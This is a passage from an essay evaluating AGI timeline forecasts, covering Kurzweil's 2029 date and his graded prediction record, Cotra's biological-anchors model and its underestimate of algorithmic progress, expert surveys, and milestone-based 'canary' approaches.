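Goertzel replied in 2007 that a working brain emulation would be an existence proof. If the emulated brain could talk and solve problems as its original did, a machine would already have human-level intelligence, whether or not anyone understood how it worked. Researchers could then study the emulation to design other AGI systems. It would be very convenient to study because they could pause it, copy it, or change one part and run it again.

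Goertzel's answer rebuts the claim that scanning would be useless without understanding. But it assumes that researchers can get an emulation running, which may itself require a good deal of understanding. A scan of the wiring does not directly show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with experience. In 1986, biologists published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, and decades later they were still trying to reproduce the worm's behaviour from it. Goertzel himself wished Kurzweil had given ranges with his dates.

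In 2011 Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and founded a brain research institute, attacked the timetable in an article for MIT's *Technology Review*, written with the computer scientist Mark Greaves. They described a "complexity brake", meaning that progress in understanding a natural system gets harder as it goes deeper, because it requires more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. They accepted that hardware might keep improving, but thought that human-level software would require a detailed scientific understanding of cognition, and that such understanding does not grow exponentially.

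Kurzweil replied within days that the brain cannot be as complicated as Allen feared, because the genome that specifies it is small. The genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, and he attributed roughly half of that to the brain. He concluded that the brain's trillions of connections must be highly repetitive. He also denied that software lags behind hardware, citing a standard planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

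The genome argument proves less than Kurzweil wanted. The genome limits the length of the instructions for building a brain, but short instructions can produce something very hard to understand, especially after years of learning. For example, the program that trains a language model is fairly short, but it produces a network of billions of learned numbers that even its makers understand only in part.

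The same example also weakens Allen's case, because the complexity brake, like Linden's criticism, applies much more to neuroscience than to language models. Kurzweil's remark about algorithms has held up better than the rest of the exchange, though one planning problem was weak evidence for it at the time. Nine years later, a much more careful forecast was wrong largely because its author expected algorithms to improve slowly.

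### From running a brain to training a model

Kurzweil considered the cost of running a mind, but with machine learning, the cost of creating one is usually the larger obstacle. OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, according to Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Although GPT-3 was far from AGI, training it on Kurzweil's $1,000 worth of 2024 hardware would take more than six years.

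In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report known as "biological anchors". It forecast when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This target differs from Kurzweil's educated human, and a model might meet either one first.

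Cotra first estimated how many operations the training would take with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so she used the brain as evidence that general intelligence is possible and considered several ways of counting the computation that went into making it. The research institute Epoch AI published a guide to the report in 2022, which gives these medians and weights:

| Anchor | What it takes as the measure of training | Median operations | Weight |
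|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network learning from tasks of seconds to minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A brain-speed model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized network learning from tasks of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
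| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized network learning from tasks of weeks to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor was too low.

Cotra put most of the weight on the three neural-network anchors. Each uses the brain's computing speed to estimate how many parameters (adjustable numbers) a network running at that speed would have, and then how much data would be needed to set them. The horizon is roughly how much the model must do before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, but one that runs a company might need months, so each lesson takes far more computation. Cotra considered the length of the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

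For the evolution anchor, the highest, she assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm. The lifetime anchor was so low that it implied the largest systems of 2020 were already fairly close to transformative. She thought this unlikely and gave the anchor a weight of only 5%.

The other half of the forecast was about how much computation developers could afford. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold, and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the richest country's GDP.

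Together these assumptions gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The calculated median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid false precision. She warned that the model probably overestimated the probability in the early years, because it left out obstacles such as regulation, and underestimated it in the later years, because researchers might have found quite different methods by then.

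Cotra's calculation was much better than Kurzweil's because she stated a probability for each year and listed her assumptions. Readers could replace any number they disagreed with and see how the date changed, and later critics could find exactly where her calculation went wrong.

### What biological anchors got wrong

In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040. Tom Davidson then extended her approach in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, allowing AI to speed up its own development. His framework uses "effective compute", the physical computation multiplied by the quality of the software. If 2025 software can do with one operation what took ten in 2020, each 2025 operation counts as ten. Adding self-improvement brought the median forward from the early 2050s to 2043.

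In 2025 John Crox checked these assumptions against Epoch AI's measurements for 2020 to 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten, he found that Cotra and Davidson had been close on both spending and the price of computation. Cotra's two-and-a-half-year halving time therefore fits the recent hardware data better than Kurzweil's accelerating curve does. Cotra and Davidson had left out the lengthening of training runs, which added some growth. The large error was in algorithms, which Cotra had expected to improve by about 30% a year. The measured rate was about 200%, so the computation needed for a given result fell to a third every year. Effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the model gave AGI in 2030.

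In the arrival-year formula, changing the growth rate alone can move the date by ten years. The medium-horizon anchor, 3 × 10³⁴ operations, is 300 billion times GPT-3's 10²³. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it reaches the anchor after about 21 years, in 2041. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, it does so after 11 years, in 2031. (Cotra's own median was later than 2041, partly because she assumed that spending and hardware growth would eventually slow.) To delay the faster forecast by ten years, the anchor would have to be about 20 billion times higher.

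Her 30% came mainly from a single study. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI had retrained successive image-recognition models until each matched AlexNet, a system from 2012. By 2019 the best model needed 44 times less computation, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two to three years, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow image test but nobody could yet do so for transformative AI. Alexander thinks the study instead understated the pace of progress, because matching AlexNet was an easy task by then, with few gains left to find, while there was still a lot to improve at the frontier. Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

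Readers of the retrospective argued about whether this was an honest mistake. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had largely decided Cotra's answer in advance, and that with a higher rate for algorithms she might have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. Alexander replied that she had little freedom, since the study she used was the only one on algorithmic progress. That is slightly too generous, because Cotra mentioned a 2013 paper by Katja Grace on six other areas of computing and chose not to examine it in detail. However, a colleague who knew that paper put its halving times at 13 to 36 months, so it would not have led her to anything like 200% a year. Even without her downward adjustment, the image study would have given only about 70% a year. The charge of social pressure is hard to disprove, but the available evidence explains most of the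 error without it.

The strange anchors had surprisingly little effect on the result. Alexander argues that the highest and lowest roughly cancel, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, would hardly change the result. He admits that this may have been luck. Other critics find the defence too easy, because averaging helps only when each estimate has some connection to the truth. If the computation in ancient worms has no bearing on training a neural network, the evolution anchor adds an arbitrary number, and the method isn't trustworthy just because that number happened to do no harm.

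Several people had noticed the weak point early. Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, objected that such an elaborate model could depend on one or two parameters that Cotra had barely researched. He was mainly worried about Moore's law and mentioned algorithms only briefly. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, predicted faster algorithmic progress than Cotra had. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for important rates instead of ranges, which would have put more probability on early dates. The model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as the median forecast of early 2026.

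Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, rejected the whole approach. He expected a new method of building AI to make the calculation irrelevant, and he thought AGI would come before 2050, either through that method or because existing ones succeeded early. Alexander gives him credit for the date but says no such new method has appeared. Yudkowsky's defenders disagree, pointing to the models that since 2024 have worked through a problem at length before answering. These models gain ability from computation used after training, which Cotra's forecast did not measure. Alexander considers this change too small to explain an error of 20 years. His view fits Crox's result, since correcting the growth rates alone brought the date to 2030.

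Forecasters still disagree about the rate of algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a review from February 2026, lists three estimates for language models, all of roughly a three- or fourfold improvement a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. This higher estimate measures the yearly drop in the computing power needed to match a level that some model has already reached. Part of that drop may come from copying the leading models, so the estimate may not apply to the leaders' own progress.

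The assumed rate of algorithmic progress makes a large difference when repeating Cotra's calculation today. If AGI needs a million times more effective compute than the best current model used, and physical computation keeps growing 3.6-fold a year, developers would get there in nine years with Cotra's 30% annual improvement in algorithms. They would take just under six years with a threefold annual improvement, and about three and a half with a 16-fold improvement.

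## Checking how earlier dated predictions turned out

People who trust Kurzweil's AGI date often point to his record on predictions that have already come due. The 86% accuracy rate in the invitation to his MIT session comes from his own marking. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and marked 115 as correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and three as wrong. The 115 correct predictions are 78% of the total. He reached 86% by adding the 12 "essentially correct" ones, which had not come true by the end of 2009 but which he expected to come true within a couple of years.

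Two groups of outside graders judged the same predictions and found 42% and 30% of them at least weakly true. Some of the gap between these figures and the forecaster's own score is probably due to generous self-grading. The rest comes from decisions that anyone scoring a forecaster has to make, starting with what counts as one prediction.

### Counting and marking

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 that seemed to be wrong. Kurzweil replied that the book contained 108 predictions, of which 89 were entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, for a combined 94%. By October he was counting 147 predictions, with 86% entirely or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, later divided the same material into 172 statements.

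There is no natural unit for counting predictions. Kurzweil wrote, for example, that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's graders marked the first half false and the second half true. The sentence scores 50% if it counts as two predictions, even though the half that came true took no foresight, but it is mostly wrong if it counts as one. Splitting can also lower a forecaster's score, because if three statements depend on a fourth that turns out false, one mistake is counted four times.

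Armstrong (2013) recruited volunteers for *Assessing Kurzweil* because he was dissatisfied with the ratings he found online. Nine people rated Kurzweil's predictions on a five-point scale from "true" to "false", with "cannot decide" in the middle, and one of them rated all 172. Of their ratings, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". A second group, organised by a colleague through the volunteering site Youtopia, was harsher, with 30% true and 57% false. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but a very poor judge of his own accuracy.

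The volunteers may have been unfair. They were mostly readers of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and some may not have known how common certain gadgets were by 2009. Kurzweil may also have overestimated how common they were. One reader proposed showing graders Kurzweil's evidence for each of his marks and counting how many changed their minds, which would at least separate ignorance of the facts from disagreement about what the predictions meant.

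In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the same book's predictions for 2019, and 34 people marked 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019* reports that 12% of the marks were true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false. The graders agreed perfectly on only five statements, all about virtual reality or simulated touch, which they marked false. Kurzweil's predictions were much less accurate 20 years ahead than ten years ahead, and he made his AGI prediction 30 years ahead.

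These percentages are shares of all the marks, so they don't show what share of the predictions came true. In 2022, a programmer reviewing the records of well-known futurists averaged the marks for each statement instead. Only three of the 105 statements averaged out to "true" after rounding. This standard is demanding in both directions, since a few dissenting marks can pull a statement's average away from either "true" or "false". Only 32 statements averaged close to "false".

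The same programmer also marked a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia, which an admirer had cited in support of the 86%, and judged four of the 59 correct. Every part of a prediction had to be true. The programmer rejected Kurzweil's prediction of computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books, for example, because only the book-sized ones existed. Wikipedia's editors chose the predictions on the list and may well have preferred striking ones to safe ones.

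| Grader | Year predicted | Number of predictions | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |
| Programmer's strict review | 1985 to 2019 | 59 | 7% | 93% |

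### Three predictions up close

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 personal computers would come in many sizes and shapes and would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", such as rings and earrings. He marked this correct, citing music players that people clipped to their blouses and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He argued that any device with a processor that serves one person is a personal computer. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, the science journalist John Rennie objected that nobody would have disagreed if Kurzweil had stopped after the sizes and shapes. Rennie is right to object to the rest, because a phone carried in a pocket is not embedded in clothing, and few people wore computers as earrings. A grader could mark the prediction correct, half correct or wrong, depending on how they read "embedded" and whether they count the sentence as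 one prediction or two.

Kurzweil's prediction about supercomputers was clearly worded. He said that by 2009 the best one would perform 20 million billion operations per second. In late 2010 the fastest machine ran at about an eighth of that speed. Kurzweil replied that IBM was already building one for a government laboratory that would reach the target and start work in 2012, which it did. Whether the prediction counts as correct therefore depends on whether the grader allows three extra years.

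Kurzweil defended such lateness by imagining how he might lose his bet with Kapor. In his film about the singularity, a computer character fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. Kurzweil admitted that Kapor would win the money in that case, but said his own vision would still be "essentially correct", because his critics think he is wrong by decades or centuries. This is a fair reply to those critics, but it is much less useful to someone who has to decide what to do before 2029. It also works only if the forecaster says beforehand how late the event can be, since the same argument could otherwise be used to extend 2033 to 2036.

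The third prediction is not counted in the 86%. In his 2001 essay on accelerating returns, Kurzweil wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year. Nothing like this had happened by 2011. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029, and in April 2026 he gave 2032, so the predicted date slipped by 21 years over 25 years. His estimate of current progress also fell, from almost half a year of life per calendar year in 2001 to about four months in 2026. His count excluded this prediction because he was grading a book from 1999, which is reasonable. But it belongs in any assessment of how well his dates hold up, especially since he presents the constancy of his AGI date as a point in its favour.

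Selective citation can also make Kurzweil's record look worse than it is. He complained, fairly, that one critic had cited five supposedly false predictions and three accurate ones and ignored nearly all the rest. Anissimov's list of seven was a weak measure of accuracy for the same reason. The remedy is to choose which predictions to assess before checking how any of them turned out.

### Easy predictions and hard ones

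Even a fair count of correct predictions gives easy and hard ones equal weight. Kurzweil marked himself correct for predicting that portable computers would become lighter and thinner, which hardly anyone in 1999 would have disputed. Rennie found the same weakness in more famous successes. Kurzweil's admirers credit him with predicting in a 1990 book that the public would use networked computers in everyday life. But the French government had begun giving telephone subscribers free terminals in 1981, and by 1987 the French were using almost three million of them to look up numbers and talk to strangers. Kurzweil was right that such use would spread, which many people in America doubted at the time, but a working example already existed.

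A bold prediction can also be reinterpreted afterwards as an easy one. In 2005 Kurzweil told the TED conference that by 2010 computers would "disappear" into clothing and the environment, with images written directly onto the retina. IEEE Spectrum pointed out that if he meant only that small digital devices would become popular, this had already happened, since his audience had smartphones in their pockets.

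A forecaster's percentage of correct predictions means little by itself. By the time of the programmer's review, the economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled public bets, mostly by betting against people who expected something drastic. He would be a good person to consult about a wild claim, but his method would never have produced an early prediction of a large change, because he waits until he is nearly sure. Under the programmer's strict marking, the physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%, so Kurzweil's 7% is normal for people who make sweeping predictions about technology.

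Armstrong wrote that even 30% was much better than chance. When readers asked how he had calculated chance, he said it was a subjective impression and that the predictions were too varied to have a base rate. A better comparison would be with what an informed person expected in 1999. One reader remembered marking agreement or disagreement in the margins of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* as a high school student and offered to look for the book. We could learn more about Kurzweil's foresight from a few dozen copies like that than from another round of grading.

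Probabilities would also help, because they let a grader penalize overconfidence separately from error. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. Kurzweil gave no probabilities for 2009, but suppose he had been 95% sure of each statement. Armstrong's nine volunteers found about 48% of the statements true, leaving out the undecided marks, which would give Kurzweil a score of 0.47. Someone who answered "50%" every time would have scored 0.25. This comparison measures only Kurzweil's assumed confidence and gives him no credit for coming up with the predictions.

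### Seventy years of dates for AI

Kurzweil is one forecaster, and most of the predictions above concern gadgets. To see how well people have predicted when AI would arrive, researchers at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute collected 257 predictions about AI from the literature, starting in the 1950s. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) found that 95 of them gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint of a range and the median of a group's answers.

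Gaps of 50 years between forecasters' dates were common, but many predictions put AI about 20 years away. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 put it between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33. A cynical explanation is that 20 years is near enough to attract interest and funding but far enough away that nobody will check. Armstrong and Sotala called the pattern weak evidence of such a preference, which seems right, since researchers in several different decades might honestly have judged AI to be about 20 years away.

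Kurzweil's fixed date does not fit this pattern. It entered the 16-to-25-year band in 2004 and left it after 2013.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, which Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, called the Maes–Garreau law. For 55 predictions, they compared the predicted arrival of AI with the year the forecaster would probably die. Only 12 predictions, or 22%, fell within five years of that date in either direction, so the law fails as a general explanation of AI dates. Kurzweil looks like one of the cases that make the idea appealing, as he will turn 81 in 2029 and has written books on living long enough to benefit.

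Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions looked the same as everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public dataset had no column recording who was an expert, only one recording how each forecaster had arrived at a date. One possible entry in that column was "expert authority", which someone had misread as meaning that the forecaster was an expert. Kurzweil, Moravec and three other people were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts, depending on whether they had mentioned their reasons on a given occasion. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in his own note and observed that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

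Armstrong then recounted the predictions by the forecaster's field, and Grace published the result:

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

These percentages are based on small numbers, but they fit the split between AGI researchers and the rest of the field over Kurzweil's date. We can't tell from them which group was right, because in 2012 people could check only the dates that had already passed.

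The dates of 15 predictions had passed by 2012, and all 15 had failed. Armstrong and Sotala thought it damning that these predictions clustered around the same number of years ahead as the rest. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because only predictions with fairly short ranges could have failed by then. Someone who said in 1970 that AI would take 60 years could not yet have been proved wrong.

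Armstrong and Sotala's theoretical argument has held up better. Experts judge well when they repeat a task often and quickly learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. People who predict AGI do so only a few times in a career and wait decades to find out. Armstrong and Sotala suggested making interim predictions so that a forecaster's assumptions can be tested sooner. They and a colleague followed this advice in a later paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), which includes Kurzweil's 1999 predictions as one of five case studies.

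### How the survey dates moved

Surveys don't depend on who chooses to publish a prediction, but their results still depend on who is asked and who answers. In an early example from 1972, the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled the audience at a lecture series in London, and the majority thought that something like human-level AI was at least 50 years away. They were right, unlike the better-known predictions from that period that failed.

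Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI*, surveyed 21 people who attended a 2009 conference on AGI, all but four of whom were doing AI research. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) gives their median dates for an AI that passes the Turing test as 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. The dates changed by only a few years when respondents imagined an extra $100 billion of funding. People who attend an AGI conference presumably expect AGI sooner than their colleagues do, but their median date for a 50% chance was 11 years later than Kurzweil's date of 2029. Many of them could still find 2029 plausible, though not likely.

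These forecasts are still hard to score. The organisers told participants who asked about the Turing test to think of an hour-long conversation, and language models have passed tests of five and 15 minutes. If a model passed an hour-long test tomorrow, the date would fall between the group's 10% and 50% years. That would be a respectable result, but the distribution is so wide that a pass in 2060 would also have been consistent with it.

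The group AI Impacts has since surveyed much larger groups of people who publish at the main machine-learning conferences. In 2016, their combined forecast was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061. According to AI Impacts, that date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

The median date moved by only one year over six years, then came forward 13 years in the next year, to 2047. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the last two surveys. The year for a 10% chance moved much less, from 2029 to 2027, while the date for the full automation of labour moved further, from 2164 to 2116. Anyone relying on the 2022 median would have had to cut their expected wait by a third within about a year, which is a good reason to treat the 2047 date as uncertain too.

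The 13-year jump between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys more likely came from many researchers changing their minds after seeing what the new models could do than from a difference in who answered. Only 17% of the researchers contacted took part in 2022 and 15% in 2023, and people who find the topic exciting may be more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about it. But because the response rates are so similar, this bias, if it exists, should have affected both surveys in roughly the same way.

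Changes in the median forecast don't show how accurate the surveys are, because nobody knows the right answer yet. The surveys also asked about smaller milestones, and some of those predictions can now be checked. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026, but chatbots could do this by early 2023. In this one example the researchers' prediction was too late, whereas most of Kurzweil's misses were too early.

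### Forecasts that were too slow, and one that was too fast

The Forecasting Research Institute has better evidence of forecasts that were too slow, because its participants state probabilities and it scores them. In a 2022 tournament, it put questions about AI to specialists and to "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting events such as elections and wars. The institute later reported that the specialists had given an 8.6% chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters 2.3%. An AI did so in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated how well models would score on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

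The superforecasters underestimated progress on several benchmarks, which is more serious than a single surprise, since events given a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen. The questions are related, though, so one misjudgement about how fast language models would improve would have thrown off all the forecasts. The institute saw the same tendency in its newer expert panel, and said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. Superforecasters tend to assume that things will continue roughly as before, which usually serves them well, but their general forecasting skill evidently did not prevent these errors.

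The AI Futures Project made the opposite error. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI companies automate their own research within about two and a half years. The scenario included figures that anyone could check, as Armstrong and Sotala had asked. In early 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the quantitative measures had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

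At 65% of the pace, AI makes about eight months of the scenario's progress in a year. A milestone that the scenario places two years after publication would take about three years. The group was grading its own predictions, as Kurzweil had, and weighing very different measures against each other takes judgement. But it reported that progress was slower than its scenario had predicted, and it expressed the delay as a rate that readers can apply to predictions that have not yet come due, which they can't do with Kurzweil's label "essentially correct".

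Forecasts don't always err in the direction you would expect from the forecaster's caution or enthusiasm. *AI 2027* was much more accurate about 2025 than anyone who thought language models had stopped improving. Its authors also meant it as one plausible course of events, and some of them expected slower progress than it described.

### Applying the record to an AGI date

If specialists have underestimated benchmark scores several times, it makes sense to raise their next estimate. Making their AGI date earlier by the same proportion also requires assuming that AGI depends on the abilities that benchmarks measure. That assumption may be wrong because researchers build benchmarks from tasks they can score, and whatever is holding AI back may be hard to score.

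Gadget predictions are less relevant to an AGI date, because many of them are about what people will buy. In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 most meetings would take place remotely. This didn't happen until 2020, when the pandemic closed offices, although the technology had been ready for years. AGI as Kurzweil defines it only has to be built, not widely adopted, so his mistakes about customers should count less against his date than his mistakes about what engineers could build.

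One commenter on Armstrong's results thought Kurzweil tended to overestimate changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software. Kurzweil expected computer chips to be made of carbon nanotubes by 2019, and they are still silicon. Several of his software predictions, including usable speech recognition and translation, came true shortly before that deadline after looking hopeless for years. If this impression is right, it makes an AGI date that now depends mainly on software slightly more credible. Nobody seems to have tested it by scoring the two kinds of prediction separately.

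Kurzweil's predictions tend to come true late, but how late AGI would be depends on whether the delay is fixed or grows with the length of the forecast. Some readers of the 2019 assessment suggested that he is ten years too early, which would move AGI from 2029 to 2039. Another thought it more likely that everything takes twice as long as he expects. He chose the 2029 date in 1999, so doubling the 30 years would give 2059. The supercomputer took 13 years instead of ten, and the same proportional delay would put AGI in 2038. A prediction for 2009 that came true in 2019 fits both readers' theories, but his predictions for 2019 can be used to test them. Most should come true by 2029 if he is ten years too early, or by 2039 if everything takes twice as long.

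## Whether the state of research is a better guide than a date

Kurzweil's record suggests that his date is too early but can't settle by how much. An obvious alternative is to set his date aside and look at the research. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. A forecast is more useful if people can find out that it is going wrong before the deadline.
2. A single year gives them nothing to check until it arrives, and it hides how unsure the forecaster is.
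3. Unsolved research problems separate present systems from AGI, and cheaper computing does not solve such problems on a schedule.
4. Researchers can check today which of these problems they have solved.

I accept most of the case for judging how close AGI is by the open research problems and ignoring predicted years. But a forecaster can fix the trouble with naming a single year and still give dates, and some research problems can be solved with more computing power.

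### Ranges, scenarios and trend lines

Goertzel complained in 2007 that Kurzweil gave no confidence intervals, which are ranges with a stated chance of containing the right answer. In *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity*, he treated Kurzweil's forecast as one plausible scenario to compare with others.

Comparing scenarios helps because each has its own early signs. A simulated mouse brain that behaved like a mouse would be evidence for Kurzweil's route through brain emulation, while a program that learned to talk by acting in a virtual world would be evidence for Goertzel's alternative. Language models trained on text came first, so anyone watching only for those two signs would have been watching the wrong laboratories. Any set of scenarios should therefore leave some probability for routes that nobody has thought of.

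Goertzel's complaint is also a reason to make better dated forecasts, like Cotra's, whose assumptions Crox could check decades before her median year.

In a 2017 essay, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former head of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, described seven common mistakes in predicting AI. One was assuming that exponential growth will continue. The iPod's memory grew from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007, and extending that trend would have given about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017. The best iPhone that year had 256. Another mistake on his list can mislead people who judge AI by the state of research. When a machine does something impressive, we assume it has the wider competence of a person who could do the same. A person who can say that a photograph shows people playing frisbee also knows roughly what shape a frisbee is, but a program that produces the same caption may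 not.

The premise about research problems and computing is only partly true. Language models improved greatly as companies trained larger ones on more data, so some problems that looked like unsolved research in 2019 were solved largely by scaling up. Sarma and colleagues think computing trends help to predict near-term progress, partly because model performance has improved fairly regularly with scale. Continuous learning, which Hassabis lists as unsolved, may need a new idea or just more computing, and probably nobody will know which until someone solves it.

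### Choosing milestones in advance

Anyone who judges by the state of research needs a list of things to check. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who then headed the Allen Institute for AI, proposed one in *MIT Technology Review* in 2020. *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"*, a critical reply, reproduces his article in full.

Etzioni wanted to identify achievements that would give early warning of human-level AI, as canaries warned miners of bad air by collapsing before it harmed people. He ruled out victories at Go, poker and video games because people had done most of the work of framing those problems. He also ruled out the Turing test because he thought a machine that passed it would already have human-level intelligence.

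He named four canaries. He set no pass marks, so the verdicts in the last column are rough.

| Canary | What Etzioni asked for | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Formulating learning problems | An AI that decides what to learn, collects and labels the data, and uses feedback | Partly met: AI agents can do much of this work once they have a goal, but people still choose most of the goals |
| Self-driving cars | Human-level driving, including in unusual situations | Partly met: driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but only within set areas |
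| AI doctors | The abilities of a human doctor across a wide range of tasks, including interviewing patients and consulting colleagues | Not met: AI handles parts of the job |
| Limited Turing tests | A substantive conversation on a rich topic | Met |

Etzioni told Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on bag because it was too large, and asked what he should do. Alexa had no answer. The leading chatbots could handle such questions by 2023, and now do so easily.

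Etzioni's canaries did not fall in the order he expected. Language models passed short versions of the Turing test, which he had treated as the final goal, while AI doctors were still a long way off. In Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), an interview with Etzioni, the philosopher John Etchemendy had already objected that a program can do well on the Turing test by misleading the judge, for example by changing the subject. GPT-4.5's dependence on a slangy persona suggests that Etchemendy had a point.

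Etzioni also wrote that after a canary collapsed there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must not do. He has been right so far, since the conversation canary collapsed at least three years ago and AGI has not arrived. But he never estimated how much time there would be. He told Stanford HAI only that a collapse would mean AI was much closer than people had thought, and that without one it was decades or perhaps centuries away.

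Etzioni chose his canaries by intuition and called them illustrative. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed a method for choosing them:

1. Ask experts for milestones on the way to the event. Machine-learning researchers describe the limits of the methods they use every day, and psychologists describe human abilities that machines lack. The organisers turn these limits into milestones.
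2. Have the experts draw a causal graph, with an arrow from A to B wherever progress on A would allow progress on B.
3. Pick out the milestones that many arrows leave, and any bottleneck that blocks a very important later milestone. These are the canaries.

The milestones they mentioned include common sense, natural language understanding, and learning from less data. One advance has led to many others before. Multi-layered networks and the standard method of training them brought unexpectedly fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition.

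This is better than a plain list because it shows why one result should matter more than another. For example, if solving continuous learning would also help models keep track of long projects and stop repeating their mistakes, it would have arrows to both and count as a canary. If it would help with neither, solving it would remove one item from Hassabis's list, but we would learn little about the others.

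The arrows are still guesses about technology that doesn't exist. Cremer and Whittlestone illustrated the method with their own suggestions and did not run it with a full panel of experts. They argue that researchers already make such guesses whenever they choose one project over another, and that drawing the graph lets other people see and challenge the guesses. They also criticise surveys of AGI dates for showing that experts disagree but not why, or what would change their minds.

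### The fire-alarm argument

A few years earlier, Yudkowsky had argued against waiting for warning signs. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. Of eight groups of three, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Yudkowsky attributes this to fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm gets people out because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so leaving isn't embarrassing. He predicted that no AI result short of AGI itself would have this effect.

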